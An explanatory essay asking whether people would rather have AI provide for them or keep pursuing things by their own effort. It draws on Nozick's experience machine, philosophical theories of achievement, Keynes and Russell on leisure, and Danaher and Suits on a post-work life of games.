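# Do people want AI to provide for them, or to pursue things by their own effort?

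## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

AI systems can now do much of what people used to do for themselves, such as writing software, drafting letters and looking for a cheaper internet contract. According to some economic projections, later systems could produce enough that many people would no longer need a job. Psychologists can help answer whether people want to live like that by studying whether they avoid effort or seek it, and economists can help by observing what people do when they no longer need a wage. Philosophy is also relevant, because people can want things that do them no good.

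Joan runs a payroll, cooks on weekdays, and has meant for fifteen years to write a novel about a ferry strike in her home town. Suppose an AI system could do four things for her, and she could accept or refuse each one separately. It could (a) supply her income and goods for life, (b) do her tax return and the weekday cooking, (c) write the novel from her notes, as well as she would have, or (d) give her the experience of having written it, with memories of the drafts and the last page, although nobody had written anything. The last offer is a small version of the "experience machine", the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined device for giving people any experience they want.

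| Offer | What Joan gets | What changes in what she does | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Income and goods | A living | She no longer has to earn; she still can, if there are jobs | People who no longer need to work |
| (b) Tax return and weekday cooking | A filed return, dinner | She stops doing two tasks | Studies of effort; surveys on which tasks people would hand over |
| (c) The novel | A finished book | She does not write it | Studies of effort; surveys on creative work |
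| (d) The experience of having written it | Memories and pride, no book | She does not write it, and neither does anyone else | Experiments on the experience machine |

Joan can accept one of these offers and refuse the next without contradicting herself. She might take the income to free her mornings for writing the novel, and being given a finished novel would then defeat the purpose. A friend who wants the story told but hates sitting at a desk could gladly accept the finished book and find the false memory absurd. Someone else might want AI to do their tax return but still want to do their own cooking.

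Much of the dispute about AI and human effort comes from failing to distinguish the four. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, describes two perspectives. Some people fear a "meaningfulness gap" as AI takes over tasks that humans find fulfilling, and others hope that AI will take over the tedious ones and leave time for something better. The fear is about offers like the novel and the hope is about offers like the tax return, so Joan could hold both. People make the same mistake when they argue from evidence. Nearly everyone is glad to have a washing machine, but that is very little evidence about whether they'd want their novels written for them. And if people refuse a life of false experiences, it doesn't follow that they would refuse a guaranteed income.

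Even the offer of income covers two situations, since Joan's job might still be there if she wanted it or might be gone. Chan and colleagues match groups who already live without ordinary employment to different AI futures: lottery winners to a sudden windfall, retirees to a long life after work, the unemployed to involuntary job loss, and spouses who live on a partner's earnings to dependence on someone else's production. They caution that none of these groups is a direct analogue for any particular future. The groups also don't help much with the cases of the novel and the false memory. For example, a lottery winner who quits her job still has to write her own book if she wants it written.

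### Provision, pursuits and chores

*Provision* means meeting a person's needs or wants without that person's effort, as parents, pensions and inheritances already do. *Delegation* is narrower, and here it always means handing an AI system a task that the person could have done. Joan delegates when she hands over the tax return, the cooking or the novel. She delegates no particular task when she accepts an income, and the false memory involves no task to hand over because nobody writes a book.

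*Effort* is the mental or physical exertion a person puts into a task, which is different from how hard the task is. Someone who glances at a difficult crossword and turns the page has put in almost no effort, while addressing two hundred envelopes is easy but takes a lot of effort. So an experiment in which people pick the easier of two tasks does not by itself show that they dislike exertion, because they may only dislike failing.

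A *chore* is an activity that a person does only for its result. A *pursuit* is an activity that she takes up partly for the sake of doing it, and which takes effort. There is a rough test for telling them apart: suppose the result turned up overnight, free, and ask whether she would still want to do the thing. Joan would not miss the tax return. She would probably miss the writing, though the word "partly" matters here, because she also wants a book at the end of it and would soon stop if the pages vanished every night. (Lying in the bath is neither a chore nor a pursuit. People do it for its own sake, but it takes no effort.)

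Cooking is harder to classify. It's a chore for Joan on a Tuesday when everybody is hungry, but her brother plans his week around it. Nobody can sort activities into chores and pursuits for everyone at once, which is a problem for any survey that asks about "cooking" or "writing" in general.

Both words depend on the distinction between *intrinsic* and *instrumental value*. A thing has intrinsic value if it is wanted or good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is wanted or good because of what it leads to. Money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value. The difficult cases are those where effort produces a feeling the person wants. If Joan writes because finishing a chapter makes her proud, then the writing is to that extent a means to pride, and a machine that gave her the pride directly would do just as well. If she wants to be the one who writes the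 book, whatever she feels afterwards, no machine can do that for her. She may not know which of these is true of her, and the fact that she writes every morning doesn't settle it, since either motive would lead her to do so.

### Three meanings of "want"

Dinner also illustrates three meanings of "want". In a survey, Joan says she prefers cooking to ordering in. This is her *stated preference*, what a person says they want or would choose. But her bank statement shows that she ordered delivery four times last week, which suggests a different *revealed preference*, what a person's actual choices, with real consequences, imply that they want. Suppose she then spent a quiet Sunday looking over the bank statement, reading about what is in the food, and thinking about how she would like to spend her evenings. She might conclude that she wants to cook twice a week and wishes she were not tempted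 to order delivery on those nights. That would be her *reflective preference*, what a person would want after thinking it over with good information, including how they want their own desires to be.

It is not obvious which of these preferences is the real one. Saying you want something commits you to nothing, and people shade their answers towards whatever sounds creditable. Purchases can also mislead, because they show what someone wants given her hours, her budget and what is on offer, and AI could change all of those. Joan ordered in because she got home at eight, but with a guaranteed income and a free afternoon she might order nothing. Nobody can observe the reflective preference, which seems the most trustworthy. Researchers can only approximate it, for instance by giving people more information or letting them decide ahead of time.

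### What is good for a person

All of this concerns what people prefer, which is a separate question from what is good for them. Philosophers commonly divide answers to the second question into three theories of wellbeing, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

*Hedonism about wellbeing* is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. A hedonist would compare the four offers by how much pleasure and pain each would bring Joan. If the false memory of writing a novel pleased her as much as a true one, and brought no more pain, a hedonist would say she was no worse off.

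On the *desire-satisfaction* theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Whether the AI-written novel makes Joan's life go better therefore depends on what exactly she wants. If she wants the novel to exist, it satisfies her desire. If she wants to have written the novel, it doesn't, and the false memory of writing it doesn't either, however sure she feels that she got her wish.

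*Objective-list* theorists hold that certain things are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them. The lists differ, but many include friendship, knowledge and achievement. If achievement is one of these goods, Joan misses out on something by accepting the finished novel, even if she is delighted with it.

Each of these theories needs a further premise to get from "people want X" to "X is good for them". A hedonist has to add that people are good at predicting their own pleasure. Joan might accept the finished novel expecting to be proud of it, and then take no pleasure in it. An objective-list theorist has to add that people want the things on the list, which they often don't. The desire theory links wanting and benefit most closely, but many of its defenders count only the desires people would still have after getting good information and giving it some thought. Even for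 them, a week of takeaway orders is weak evidence of what is good for someone. People can also refuse an offer that would have done them good.

Empirical researchers mostly work with measures of wellbeing rather than theories of it. Chan and colleagues distinguish *affective* wellbeing (positive and negative emotion), *evaluative* wellbeing (people's judgement of their life as a whole) and *eudaimonic* wellbeing (purpose, autonomy and personal growth). These match hedonism, desire satisfaction and the objective list loosely at best. Researchers usually measure all three by self-report, and a person can report a strong sense of purpose without having achieved anything. Still, the measures often respond differently to the same event, so anyone who claims that a group is "doing well" without work needs to specify which measure the researchers used.

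### Which offers people can already take up

Part of the chores offer can now be bought. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended its "dots" to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan of its chatbot, ChatGPT. A dot is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own over hours or days. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples, including catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, starting a refund request once the user approves, and looking out for apartments. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots can also order groceries and book restaurant tables. Joan would still have to cook the groceries. She would also have to confirm every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so she would still make some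 of the decisions.

According to OpenAI figures in the same Mediasat report, ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of whom pay. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) gives a figure that doesn't come from a seller. Its Elon University survey found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. None of these figures measures how much people delegate to AI. Of the users in that survey, 77% used the models for informal learning, which may well add to the effort they make, and 37% used them for creative projects, which could range from asking for a rhyme to asking for a whole poem.

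The most striking figures on AI doing skilled work come from programming. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that its AI assistant, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution". Anthropic, which sells Claude, also acknowledged that outsiders had not verified several of its operating metrics. Google put the AI-generated share of its own new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that the share across the industry has not been measured.

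Whether having an AI write code is more like the tax return or the novel depends on the programmer. Some people took up programming because they enjoy it, and others only wanted a working program. The percentages combine both groups, and they reflect what employers want at least as much as what programmers would choose.

There is closer evidence for novels. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon. The detection flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written in 20% of the books, and the flagged books' share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to roughly 20% in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear how far to trust these exact percentages, because detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced (*Is This Book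 AI-Generated?*, 2026).

Those sales do not reveal a preference for AI-written novels, because none of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Only the people who published them chose to use AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention one who goes by Coral Hart and reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in one year under 21 pen names, selling roughly 50,000 copies. For someone publishing at that rate, writing a novel is presumably closer to a chore than to the project Joan has been putting off for fifteen years.

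The other two offers remain hypothetical. Nobody can buy the memory of having written a book, and no AI system yet supplies people in general with a living. Chan and colleagues call the future extent of automation highly uncertain, with some economists expecting modest or gradual effects.

There are three main views about what people would choose if they had all four. One is that people want to do things as well as have them, so Joan would turn down both the finished novel and the false memory even if both were free. Another is that people would rather be provided for, and that much of their attachment to effort would fade once a good enough substitute became cheap. The third is that people want AI to take the chores and leave them the pursuits, so Joan would hand over the tax return and get on with the ferry strike.

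## The view that people want to do things, not only to have them

The best-known argument for the first view is Nozick's experience machine. He introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book of political philosophy, while asking whether only an animal's felt experiences limit what people may do to it. To find out, he asked whether felt experiences are all that matters to people.

In the section headed "The Experience Machine", he imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. In fact she is floating in a tank with electrodes in her brain. She picks two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is in the tank, she believes it is all really happening. Others can plug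 in too, so she needn't stay out to look after them. He asks whether the reader would plug in.

Nozick told the story again in *The Examined Life* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the main difference as the time spent on the machine, which is two years in the first version and a lifetime in the second. This is slightly inaccurate, because the 1974 text already includes the option of plugging in for life, and two years is only the length of each programme. The later version drops the breaks between programmes, which some people give as their reason for refusing. Its question is also whether life on the machine would be the best possible life, or tie for best, so showing that it beats a life of torture wouldn't be enough.

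Nozick changed his conclusion more than he changed the story. In 1974 he concluded that something besides experience matters to us, which is a claim about what people care about. By 1989 he held that a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### The argument

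Nozick does not number his steps, but they come to something like this:

1. If only how our lives feel from the inside matters to us, we have no reason to refuse a machine that would make them feel better than they otherwise could.
2. The experience machine would make them feel better than they otherwise could.
3. But we do have a reason to refuse it.
4. So something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

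The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true by stipulation, so most of the dispute is about the third. Nozick offers three reasons for refusing to enter the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has been in the tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor cruel, because he has no character at all. Finally, the machine confines people to a man-made reality, and many of them want contact with something deeper.

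The first reason matters most for Joan. Nozick adds that people want the experience of some activities only because they already want to do them. Joan would hardly care about the feeling of having written a novel if she had no interest in writing one. He then asks why people want to do these things rather than merely experience them, but he doesn't answer.

To show that people have a reason to refuse, and not only that they would, one could argue that if most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, then reality is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this as a deduction, because what most people care about doesn't entail anything about what is worth caring about. Most people value wealth too, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is making a mistake.

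The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Many people would give up a great deal of pleasure to stay in contact with reality, and one good explanation is that such contact is worth having. This kind of inference can be strong without being conclusive, but rival explanations weaken it. The main rival here is status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement because it is the current one. The same caution applies if the question is only what people want, because a refusal might come from fear of being in a tank rather than from a wish to act in the world.

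In 1989 Nozick added a case without a tank. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfactions that all rested on deceptions he never detected. In this life, critics only pretend to admire his art, his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and his apparently loving children detest him. This is good evidence that people care about more than feelings, but much weaker evidence that they want to do things themselves, because the deceived artist really did make his art.

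### The machine that delivers real results

Nozick then imagines other machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* would turn a person into whatever sort of person she'd like to be, as long as she was still herself. This addresses the second reason, but he thinks surely nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then enter the experience machine. Perhaps, then, people want to make a difference in the world, so he imagines a *result machine*, which produces any result in the world that the person would have produced and makes her contribution to any joint project.

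He never claims that people would refuse the result machine. He declines to go into the details, and writes of all these machines: "What is most disturbing about them is their living of our lives for us." He points out that "to live" is an active verb, and suggests that perhaps we desire to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality, which no machine can do for us. This is more tentative than his view of the first two machines, which he was confident people would refuse. He says only that something about the third is disturbing, and people often accept offers they find disturbing.

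The result machine is a much closer match than the tank to an AI system that delivers real results. If Joan accepts the finished novel, there is a real book about the ferry strike, her brother can read it, and nobody is deceived unless she pretends to have written it, but she hasn't done it herself. Nozick's machine produces only what the person would have produced anyway, whereas an AI system might also produce things that were beyond her. Turning it down could therefore mean a greater loss, especially where other people need the result. No patients are waiting for Joan's novel, but a medical researcher who refused a finished cure because she wanted to find it herself would be putting her own project ahead of her patients.

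His first reason for refusing still applies with the other machine, since Joan hasn't written the book in either case. But the reason applies only to "certain things", and he doesn't say which, so it doesn't give Joan a reason to do her own tax return.

The second reason still applies, but less strongly. Joan, who gets her novel without writing it, still goes to work, loses her temper and is kind to her neighbours, so she has a character. She misses the traits that writing the book would have developed in her, such as the patience to keep working on a bad chapter. That loss is small for one book, but it would be larger if a result machine did everything, since she would then have few occasions to be patient or brave.

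The third reason mostly doesn't apply, because the world she lives in is as real as it was before. The 1989 text has a more demanding version, in which people want particular kinds of contact with reality, including changing it and creating new things in it themselves. That version is still an objection to the finished novel, but only because it includes the first reason.

Refusing the experience machine is weak evidence of what a person thinks about AI unless they explain why they refused. Someone who refuses because nothing in the machine is real has no such complaint about an AI-written novel, but someone who refuses because she wouldn't be doing anything can object to the novel for the same reason.

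God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, imagines a person who uses three machines. The transformation machine makes him a highly talented doctor, the result machine produces a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine gives him the experience of discovering the cure through his own research. He has the talent, the cure is real, and he feels that he found it. If he still lacks something, it must be the link between his talent and the cure. Theories of achievement are attempts to describe that link and explain why anyone should care about it.

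### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford summarises one of the most detailed of these theories, her own, in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a series of posts by women in philosophy. She argues that an achievement is a difficult process that culminates in a product, which the person brings about competently. An acorn's growth into an oak isn't an achievement, although it has a process and a product. Tying your shoelaces isn't one either, unless you have only one arm. Nor is reaching the top of Everest by helicopter, although it gets you to the same place as climbing. She requires competence rather than a reliable method because luck often contributes to achievements, as it did to the development of penicillin.

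An achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless. Standing on top of a mountain has no value in itself, so Bradford looks for the value in the process of getting there. She is a *perfectionist* in the philosophical sense, which means she thinks it is good for people to exercise certain characteristically human capacities. These include reason, which people exercise by acting competently, and the will, which they exercise by doing difficult things.

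Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, retells the case that Bradford uses to show that difficulty itself adds value. Smith and Jones write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mixture of frustrating and productive days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford judges that Jones's is the greater achievement, and since the novels are equally good, the extra difficulty must explain it. (By difficulty she means how much effort the thing takes the person, so for her the two go together.)

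Hirji is not persuaded, because much of what made Jones's life hard had nothing to do with writing. She adapts a case from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*, in which William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to grammar school and on to the London theatres, while Judith does household chores, is forced to marry, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith had to try harder than William, then on Bradford's theory her achievement has more essential value, which is Bradford's term for the value it has just as an achievement. The theory also implies that Judith would have achieved less, in that sense, if her life had been easier and her poems better. Hirji accepts that there is something deeply impressive about Judith writing anything at all. But most of Judith's effort went into making it possible to write, and she never had the chance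 to use her gift fully. Hirji proposes that an achievement should test the limit of some human capacity, which might be creativity rather than the will.

Joan's weekday cooking is a very mild version of Judith's chores. If an AI system took it over and Joan wrote the same novel with less of a struggle to find the time, her achievement would have slightly less essential value according to Bradford's theory. According to Hirji's, it need not lose any value, and it could be greater if Joan used the spare hours to write better chapters. Hirji seems right about this, since people don't generally think less of a novel because its author had a dishwasher. People who care about achievement therefore have no reason to turn down help with chores, and some reason to welcome it.

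In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka returns to the experience machine and argues that people on it lack a "rational connection to reality". One part of this connection is knowledge, where a person's beliefs match the world and the match isn't luck. The other is achievement, where the world comes to match the person's goals, again not by luck. For the doctor with the three machines, the world matches his goal, but his own research didn't make it match.

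Hurka also compares achievements with a scoring method that he calls artificial but illustrative. Each goal that a person achieves without luck scores 1, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Joan's novel needs a sound plot and a convincing town. For the plot, she has to work out how the strike starts and how it ends. For the town, she has to learn how the harbour worked and how people there talk. These four smallest goals score 1 each. The plot and the town score 3 each, because each has two goals beneath it. The finished novel has six goals beneath it and scores 7. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, while seven unconnected goals would score only 7. If Joan did everything except finish the book, she would still score 10.

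Hurka thinks there is extra value in achieving a goal that is good in itself. If people could produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button, someone could still go through the difficult procedures of farming or medicine, but she wouldn't be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise have gone without. So when a machine can supply the result, a pursuit can lose some of its value even if nobody stops the person from pursuing it. This affects novels less than farming, since readers who have one novel on a subject can still use another.

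John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who write on the ethics of technology, apply the idea of achievement to automated workplaces. They judge an achievement by four things: (i) the value of what the person produces, (ii) whether she plays a significant part in producing it that isn't due to luck, (iii) how much effort, time, attention and stress it involves, and (iv) whether she does it voluntarily. They weigh these together instead of requiring all four. A man who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and an opera is no less of an achievement because Mozart found it easy to write.

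They argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" by weakening the first three. It can leave people with less valuable tasks, weaken the link between what they do and what the workplace produces, and reduce the effort and sacrifice they put into the work. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has lost the part of the job that took judgement, while an engineer who designs a car for robots to build has kept most of that part of her job. Even people who direct machines can have a weaker claim to achievement. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, created and supervised it but weren't responsible for its particular winning moves.

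Danaher and Nyholm suggest, as one remedy, looking for achievement outside work, in hobbies, sports and art, although they warn that AI could open gaps there too. A gap at work needn't mean that people achieve less overall. If Joan lost the payroll job, kept her income and spent her mornings writing, she might well achieve more.

### Three ways to get a novel

We can try these theories on three versions of Joan's novel. We assume that the books are equally good and that she freely chooses how to produce each one, so that only her own part in the work varies.

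| | Joan writes it unaided | Joan writes it and an AI system edits it | An AI system writes it from a one-line request |
|---|---|---|---|
| How difficult is it for her? | Very | Less, depending on what she leaves to the editor | Not at all |
| Does her competence produce the book? | Yes | Yes, if she judges the changes herself | Only her competence at asking |
| Which smaller goals does she achieve on the way? | All of them | Most of them | None |
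| What does it cost her? | Years | Somewhat less time | A minute |

On all of these theories, writing the novel unaided is an achievement and requesting it in one line is not much of one. Joan causes the book to exist and can count on getting one, but only in the way that someone who orders a portrait does. On Hurka's count, her request scores 1 because she reaches the top goal with nothing beneath it, while writing the book scored 17. The book may still be a pleasure to read, and she may still be glad to own it.

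Whether the edited novel is the writer's own achievement depends on the editing. Novelists have always had human editors, and few people think a book stops being the writer's because she took advice on it. If the AI system corrects her commas and points out that a character changes age in chapter nine, she has still done nearly everything she would have done alone. If it rewrites the dull chapters and she accepts every change with one click, those chapters aren't her achievement, even if she could have written them. In cases between these two, a lot depends on whether she can tell a good change from a bad one and takes the trouble to do so.

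Joan's case, in which she is offered a novel written from her notes, is also in between. Those notes could hold fifteen years of thinking about the strike and the town, and she deserves credit for that. But she hasn't turned them into a book, which is the part she has been putting off. Somebody else might spend a year directing an AI system, rejecting forty drafts and rearranging the chapters. That could be difficult and done competently, and so it could be an achievement, although more like a film director's than a novelist's. On all these theories, a person who uses AI can still achieve something, depending on how much is left for her to do and whether she does it well.

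### Effort that seems worthless

If difficulty is good in itself, it seems to be good even when it is unnecessary. Joan could copy out a 300-page novel by hand instead of printing it. That would take weeks of effort and some skill, and it would produce a finished copy, but most people would think she had wasted her time.

Bradford answers a very similar objection, about washing all your clothes in a basin with a washboard. She accepts that this would be an achievement with some value. She points out that people choose to do such things, like baking bread, brewing beer and taking up carpentry, when they could easily get better bread or beer. She takes leisure as evidence of what people value, because they spend it on what they think is worth doing for its own sake. The reason not to wash clothes by hand is that the time could go to more valuable achievements.

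Bradford's hobbyists are evidence about what people want, since nobody pays them. But they chose those hobbies, so they may not be typical, and Bradford grants that people spend much of their leisure on passive pleasures. Her reply defends the theory best when people are busy. Someone with a guaranteed income and decades of free time would have fewer competing claims on her day, and it is still hard to believe that she would have a reason to copy out novels.

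Danaher and Nyholm reply that effort only counts if it isn't arbitrary. Nobody earns praise for making a task harder for no reason, and finding an easier way to do it can itself be an achievement. That deals with the copying, but it could rule out too much. If effort is arbitrary whenever a person could have avoided it, then all the effort of writing a novel becomes arbitrary once an AI system can write the same one. But "arbitrary" can't just mean "avoidable", since a golfer could carry the ball to the hole and uses clubs because she wants the difficulty. Hurka thinks that if difficulty is good, then loving an activity for being difficult is a second good.

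Hurka has the better answer to the copying case, although his simplest way of counting gets it badly wrong. That method gives each of the 300 pages a score of 1 and the finished copy a score of 301, for a total of 601, far more than Joan got for writing her own book. But he suggests counting different kinds of smaller goals rather than just their number, and he allows for a stronger rule that an achievement has no significant value if all its smaller goals are of the same repetitive type. Copying page 200 is the same task as copying page 199, whereas writing page 200 may mean finding out that the strike can't end the way Joan had planned and going back to change the beginning. That difference remains even if there is a printer in the room or an AI system that could have written the page for her.

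## The view that people would rather be provided for

A hedonist would agree that writing page 200 is more interesting than copying it, but would say this is the only reason writing it is better for Joan. On this view, effort matters only for what it feels like and what it leads to. Joan has a reason to keep her mornings at the desk if she enjoys them, but if she hates them and only looks forward to holding the book, she should take the finished one. The hedonist would also say that Jones, who agonized over his novel, gained nothing over Smith by suffering more.

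Hedonists still have to explain why so many people say they want to struggle for things. They can say that the wish is a habit formed under scarcity. For most of history, people who didn't exert themselves went hungry, so parents taught their children to admire hard work. The habit persisted after food became plentiful, much as people still crave sugar now that it is easy to get. If that is right, people who grew up with everything they needed might not miss having to make an effort.

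Scarcity is a plausible explanation for why people want to strive, but it doesn't show that the wish is mistaken. Scarcity can also explain why people like to rest, since saving energy helps someone who is short of food, and that doesn't make rest worthless. The explanation also doesn't show that the wish would fade, since people still crave sugar where food is plentiful. But if scarcity makes people want to strive whether or not it is good for them, their wanting to is only weak evidence that it is.

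### Keynes and Russell on leisure

Others who hold this view argue that people who don't have to earn a living are free to decide what to do all day. The economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous version of this argument during the Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires annual growth of only 1.4% to 2.1%.

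Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, such as hunger, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He thought the relative needs might have no limit. He expected the absolute needs to stop being a problem if there were no important wars and no important growth in population. People would then prefer to spend their energies on other things. They would still work, perhaps fifteen hours a week, partly to share out what work was left and partly because "the old Adam" in them would need some work to be content.

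He was far from sure they would enjoy the rest of the week. He pointed to well-off wives who no longer had to cook and mend but could find nothing they liked better, and to the rich in general, most of whom he thought had failed to make anything of their freedom. He blamed this on centuries of being trained to strive, and expected people to do better with a little more experience. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, Robert Skidelsky (2019) similarly argues that people still dread the end of work because working for a living has been humanity's main occupation throughout history.

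In 1930, Keynes predicted that within a hundred years productivity would rise rapidly and the working week would shrink to fifteen hours, as Friedman notes in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). With that period nearly over, he looks right about productivity but wrong about working hours. Average income per head in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level, but full-time employees there still work more than thirty hours a week.

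This doesn't necessarily show that people would rather have more things than more leisure. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, Keynes didn't foresee that the well-off would take most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Most employees also can't choose their hours freely. Joan can't do two-fifths of the payroll for two-fifths of the pay unless her employer agrees. These reasons don't explain why some well-off people who could afford to cut their hours don't. They may like their work, or they may be chasing Keynes's relative needs, which no amount of growth will satisfy. Lottery winners and retired people are better evidence of what people want because they have more choice.

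In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argues that people work so much because they believe work is virtuous. He traces the belief to the time before industry, when warriors and priests took the surplus that peasants produced. They took it by force at first, but later found they needed less force if peasants believed hard work was their duty. Machines have since removed the need for most of that labour, but people still believe in the duty. Russell imagines pin-makers who work eight hours a day until someone invents a way to make pins twice as fast. People don't want more pins, so the pin-makers could all work four hours. In practice, he says, half of them lose their jobs and the other half still work eight hours.

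Russell's argument leaves out what the sacked pin-makers do next. Many would find jobs making things that people couldn't previously afford, and a lot of economic growth since 1932 has happened that way. Russell might reply that they'd have preferred the free afternoons, but he has little evidence about what workers want, mainly that he has never heard a working man say he longs for the morning so he can get back to his toil.

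Despite his title, Russell wants people to be active in their leisure. He proposes a four-hour working day. He admits that a man who has worked long hours all his life will be bored if he suddenly stops, but he thinks education could change that. He thinks people settle for cinemas and football matches because work has used up their energy, and that with more leisure they would take up active pleasures again. Young writers would no longer have to write potboilers to support themselves while they work on serious books. So Russell would presumably tell Joan to take the income and get on with her novel. He and Keynes both want to free people from necessary work, but neither gives her a reason to have the novel written for her.

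### Danaher's case against work

John Danaher, who warned with Nyholm about achievement gaps at work, would still welcome the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always recognize. In a chapter from the same year, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, he defines work as what people do for pay, and he prefers not to argue that people who like their jobs are deluded.

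He claims instead that even good jobs belong to a bad system, in which employers have arbitrary power over workers, jobs are becoming less secure, pay is very unequal, and work takes over people's free time and thoughts. He compares this to a collective action problem, where each person does what is sensible for her but the result is bad for most of them. Suppose Joan answers email at ten at night to look keen. Her colleagues do the same, so none of them looks keener than the rest, and they all lose their evenings. He also claims that people could live better without work. He needs both claims, because someone who accepted only the first could try to improve jobs instead of abolishing them.

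The second claim runs into a difficulty that Danaher raises himself. Machines good enough to end work wouldn't stop at the tedious parts. They would also make scientific discoveries and relieve suffering, which are among the things people might hope to do with their free time. He considers two responses:

- In a *Cyborg Utopia*, people would merge with machines in order to stay useful.
- In a *Virtual Utopia*, people would leave the useful tasks to machines and spend their time on games and crafts, as well as on friends and family.

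He prefers the second, because the first is technically uncertain and might pull everyone back into work. (His book opens with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent." In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* he confessed to some hyperbole, and explained that he meant people are becoming less useful for changing the world.)

### A life of games

Danaher takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue based on Aesop's fable. In the fable, a grasshopper plays all summer while the ants store food, and then he starves. Suits makes the grasshopper the hero and has him argue that prudent people give up good things only when they have to, and aim never to have to, so the whole point of work is to make work unnecessary.

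The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes two of Suits's definitions of playing a game. The short one is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The longer one has four parts, which a 400-metre race illustrates. The runners have a goal that can be described without mentioning the race (crossing a line), a permitted means of reaching it (running round the track), and rules against more efficient means, such as cutting across the grass. They accept those rules only because the rules make the race possible.

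Suits then asks what people would do if they could have anything by snapping their fingers, from a beautiful house to a complete understanding of the universe. In the New Statesman's (2019) retelling, they would eventually go back to carpentry and bricklaying for the challenge. Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), calls such activities "games by default". Unlike chess, which was designed as a game, they become games only because a machine could do them instead. Joan's writing would also be a game by default in Suits's utopia.

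So Suits's utopians have everything they need and still pursue things, but they are no longer useful, since nobody needs the house that the carpenter builds. The disagreement with the first view is therefore narrower than it looked. People on both sides can expect others to keep making an effort, but they differ over whether that effort has to be useful to anyone.

Danaher thinks activities can be worthwhile even when they aren't needed. He calls games trivial because they serve no larger purpose, but points out that the skills, friendships and frustrations in them are real. A blacksmith who no longer has to sell her swords can spend as long on each one as it deserves. People with no clients or employers to please are also freer to live as they choose. He adds that people who care about others should sometimes stop trying to be useful. If driverless cars are safer, someone who insists on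 driving puts other people at risk for her own satisfaction, as a medical researcher would by turning down a finished cure.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke, whose objections Danaher discusses on his blog, doubts that any known game would keep Suits's utopians from getting bored. Tic-tac-toe has a known solution, snakes and ladders is pure luck, and even chess might become boring with endless time to study it. Danaher replies that people could play an endless series of games, even if each might eventually become boring. He also points out that a machine's solution to a game may not help a human player. People still play chess decades after computers began beating the world champion, which supports his point.

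Suits himself raises a harder problem at the end of the book. The grasshopper has a vision in which the utopians who went back to building houses and doing science decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They win over everyone else and ban the machines. Eventually everyone believes that humanity needs this work to survive. If anyone convinced them that they were only playing, they would feel that their lives had come to nothing, and the grasshopper's listener imagines them vanishing immediately.

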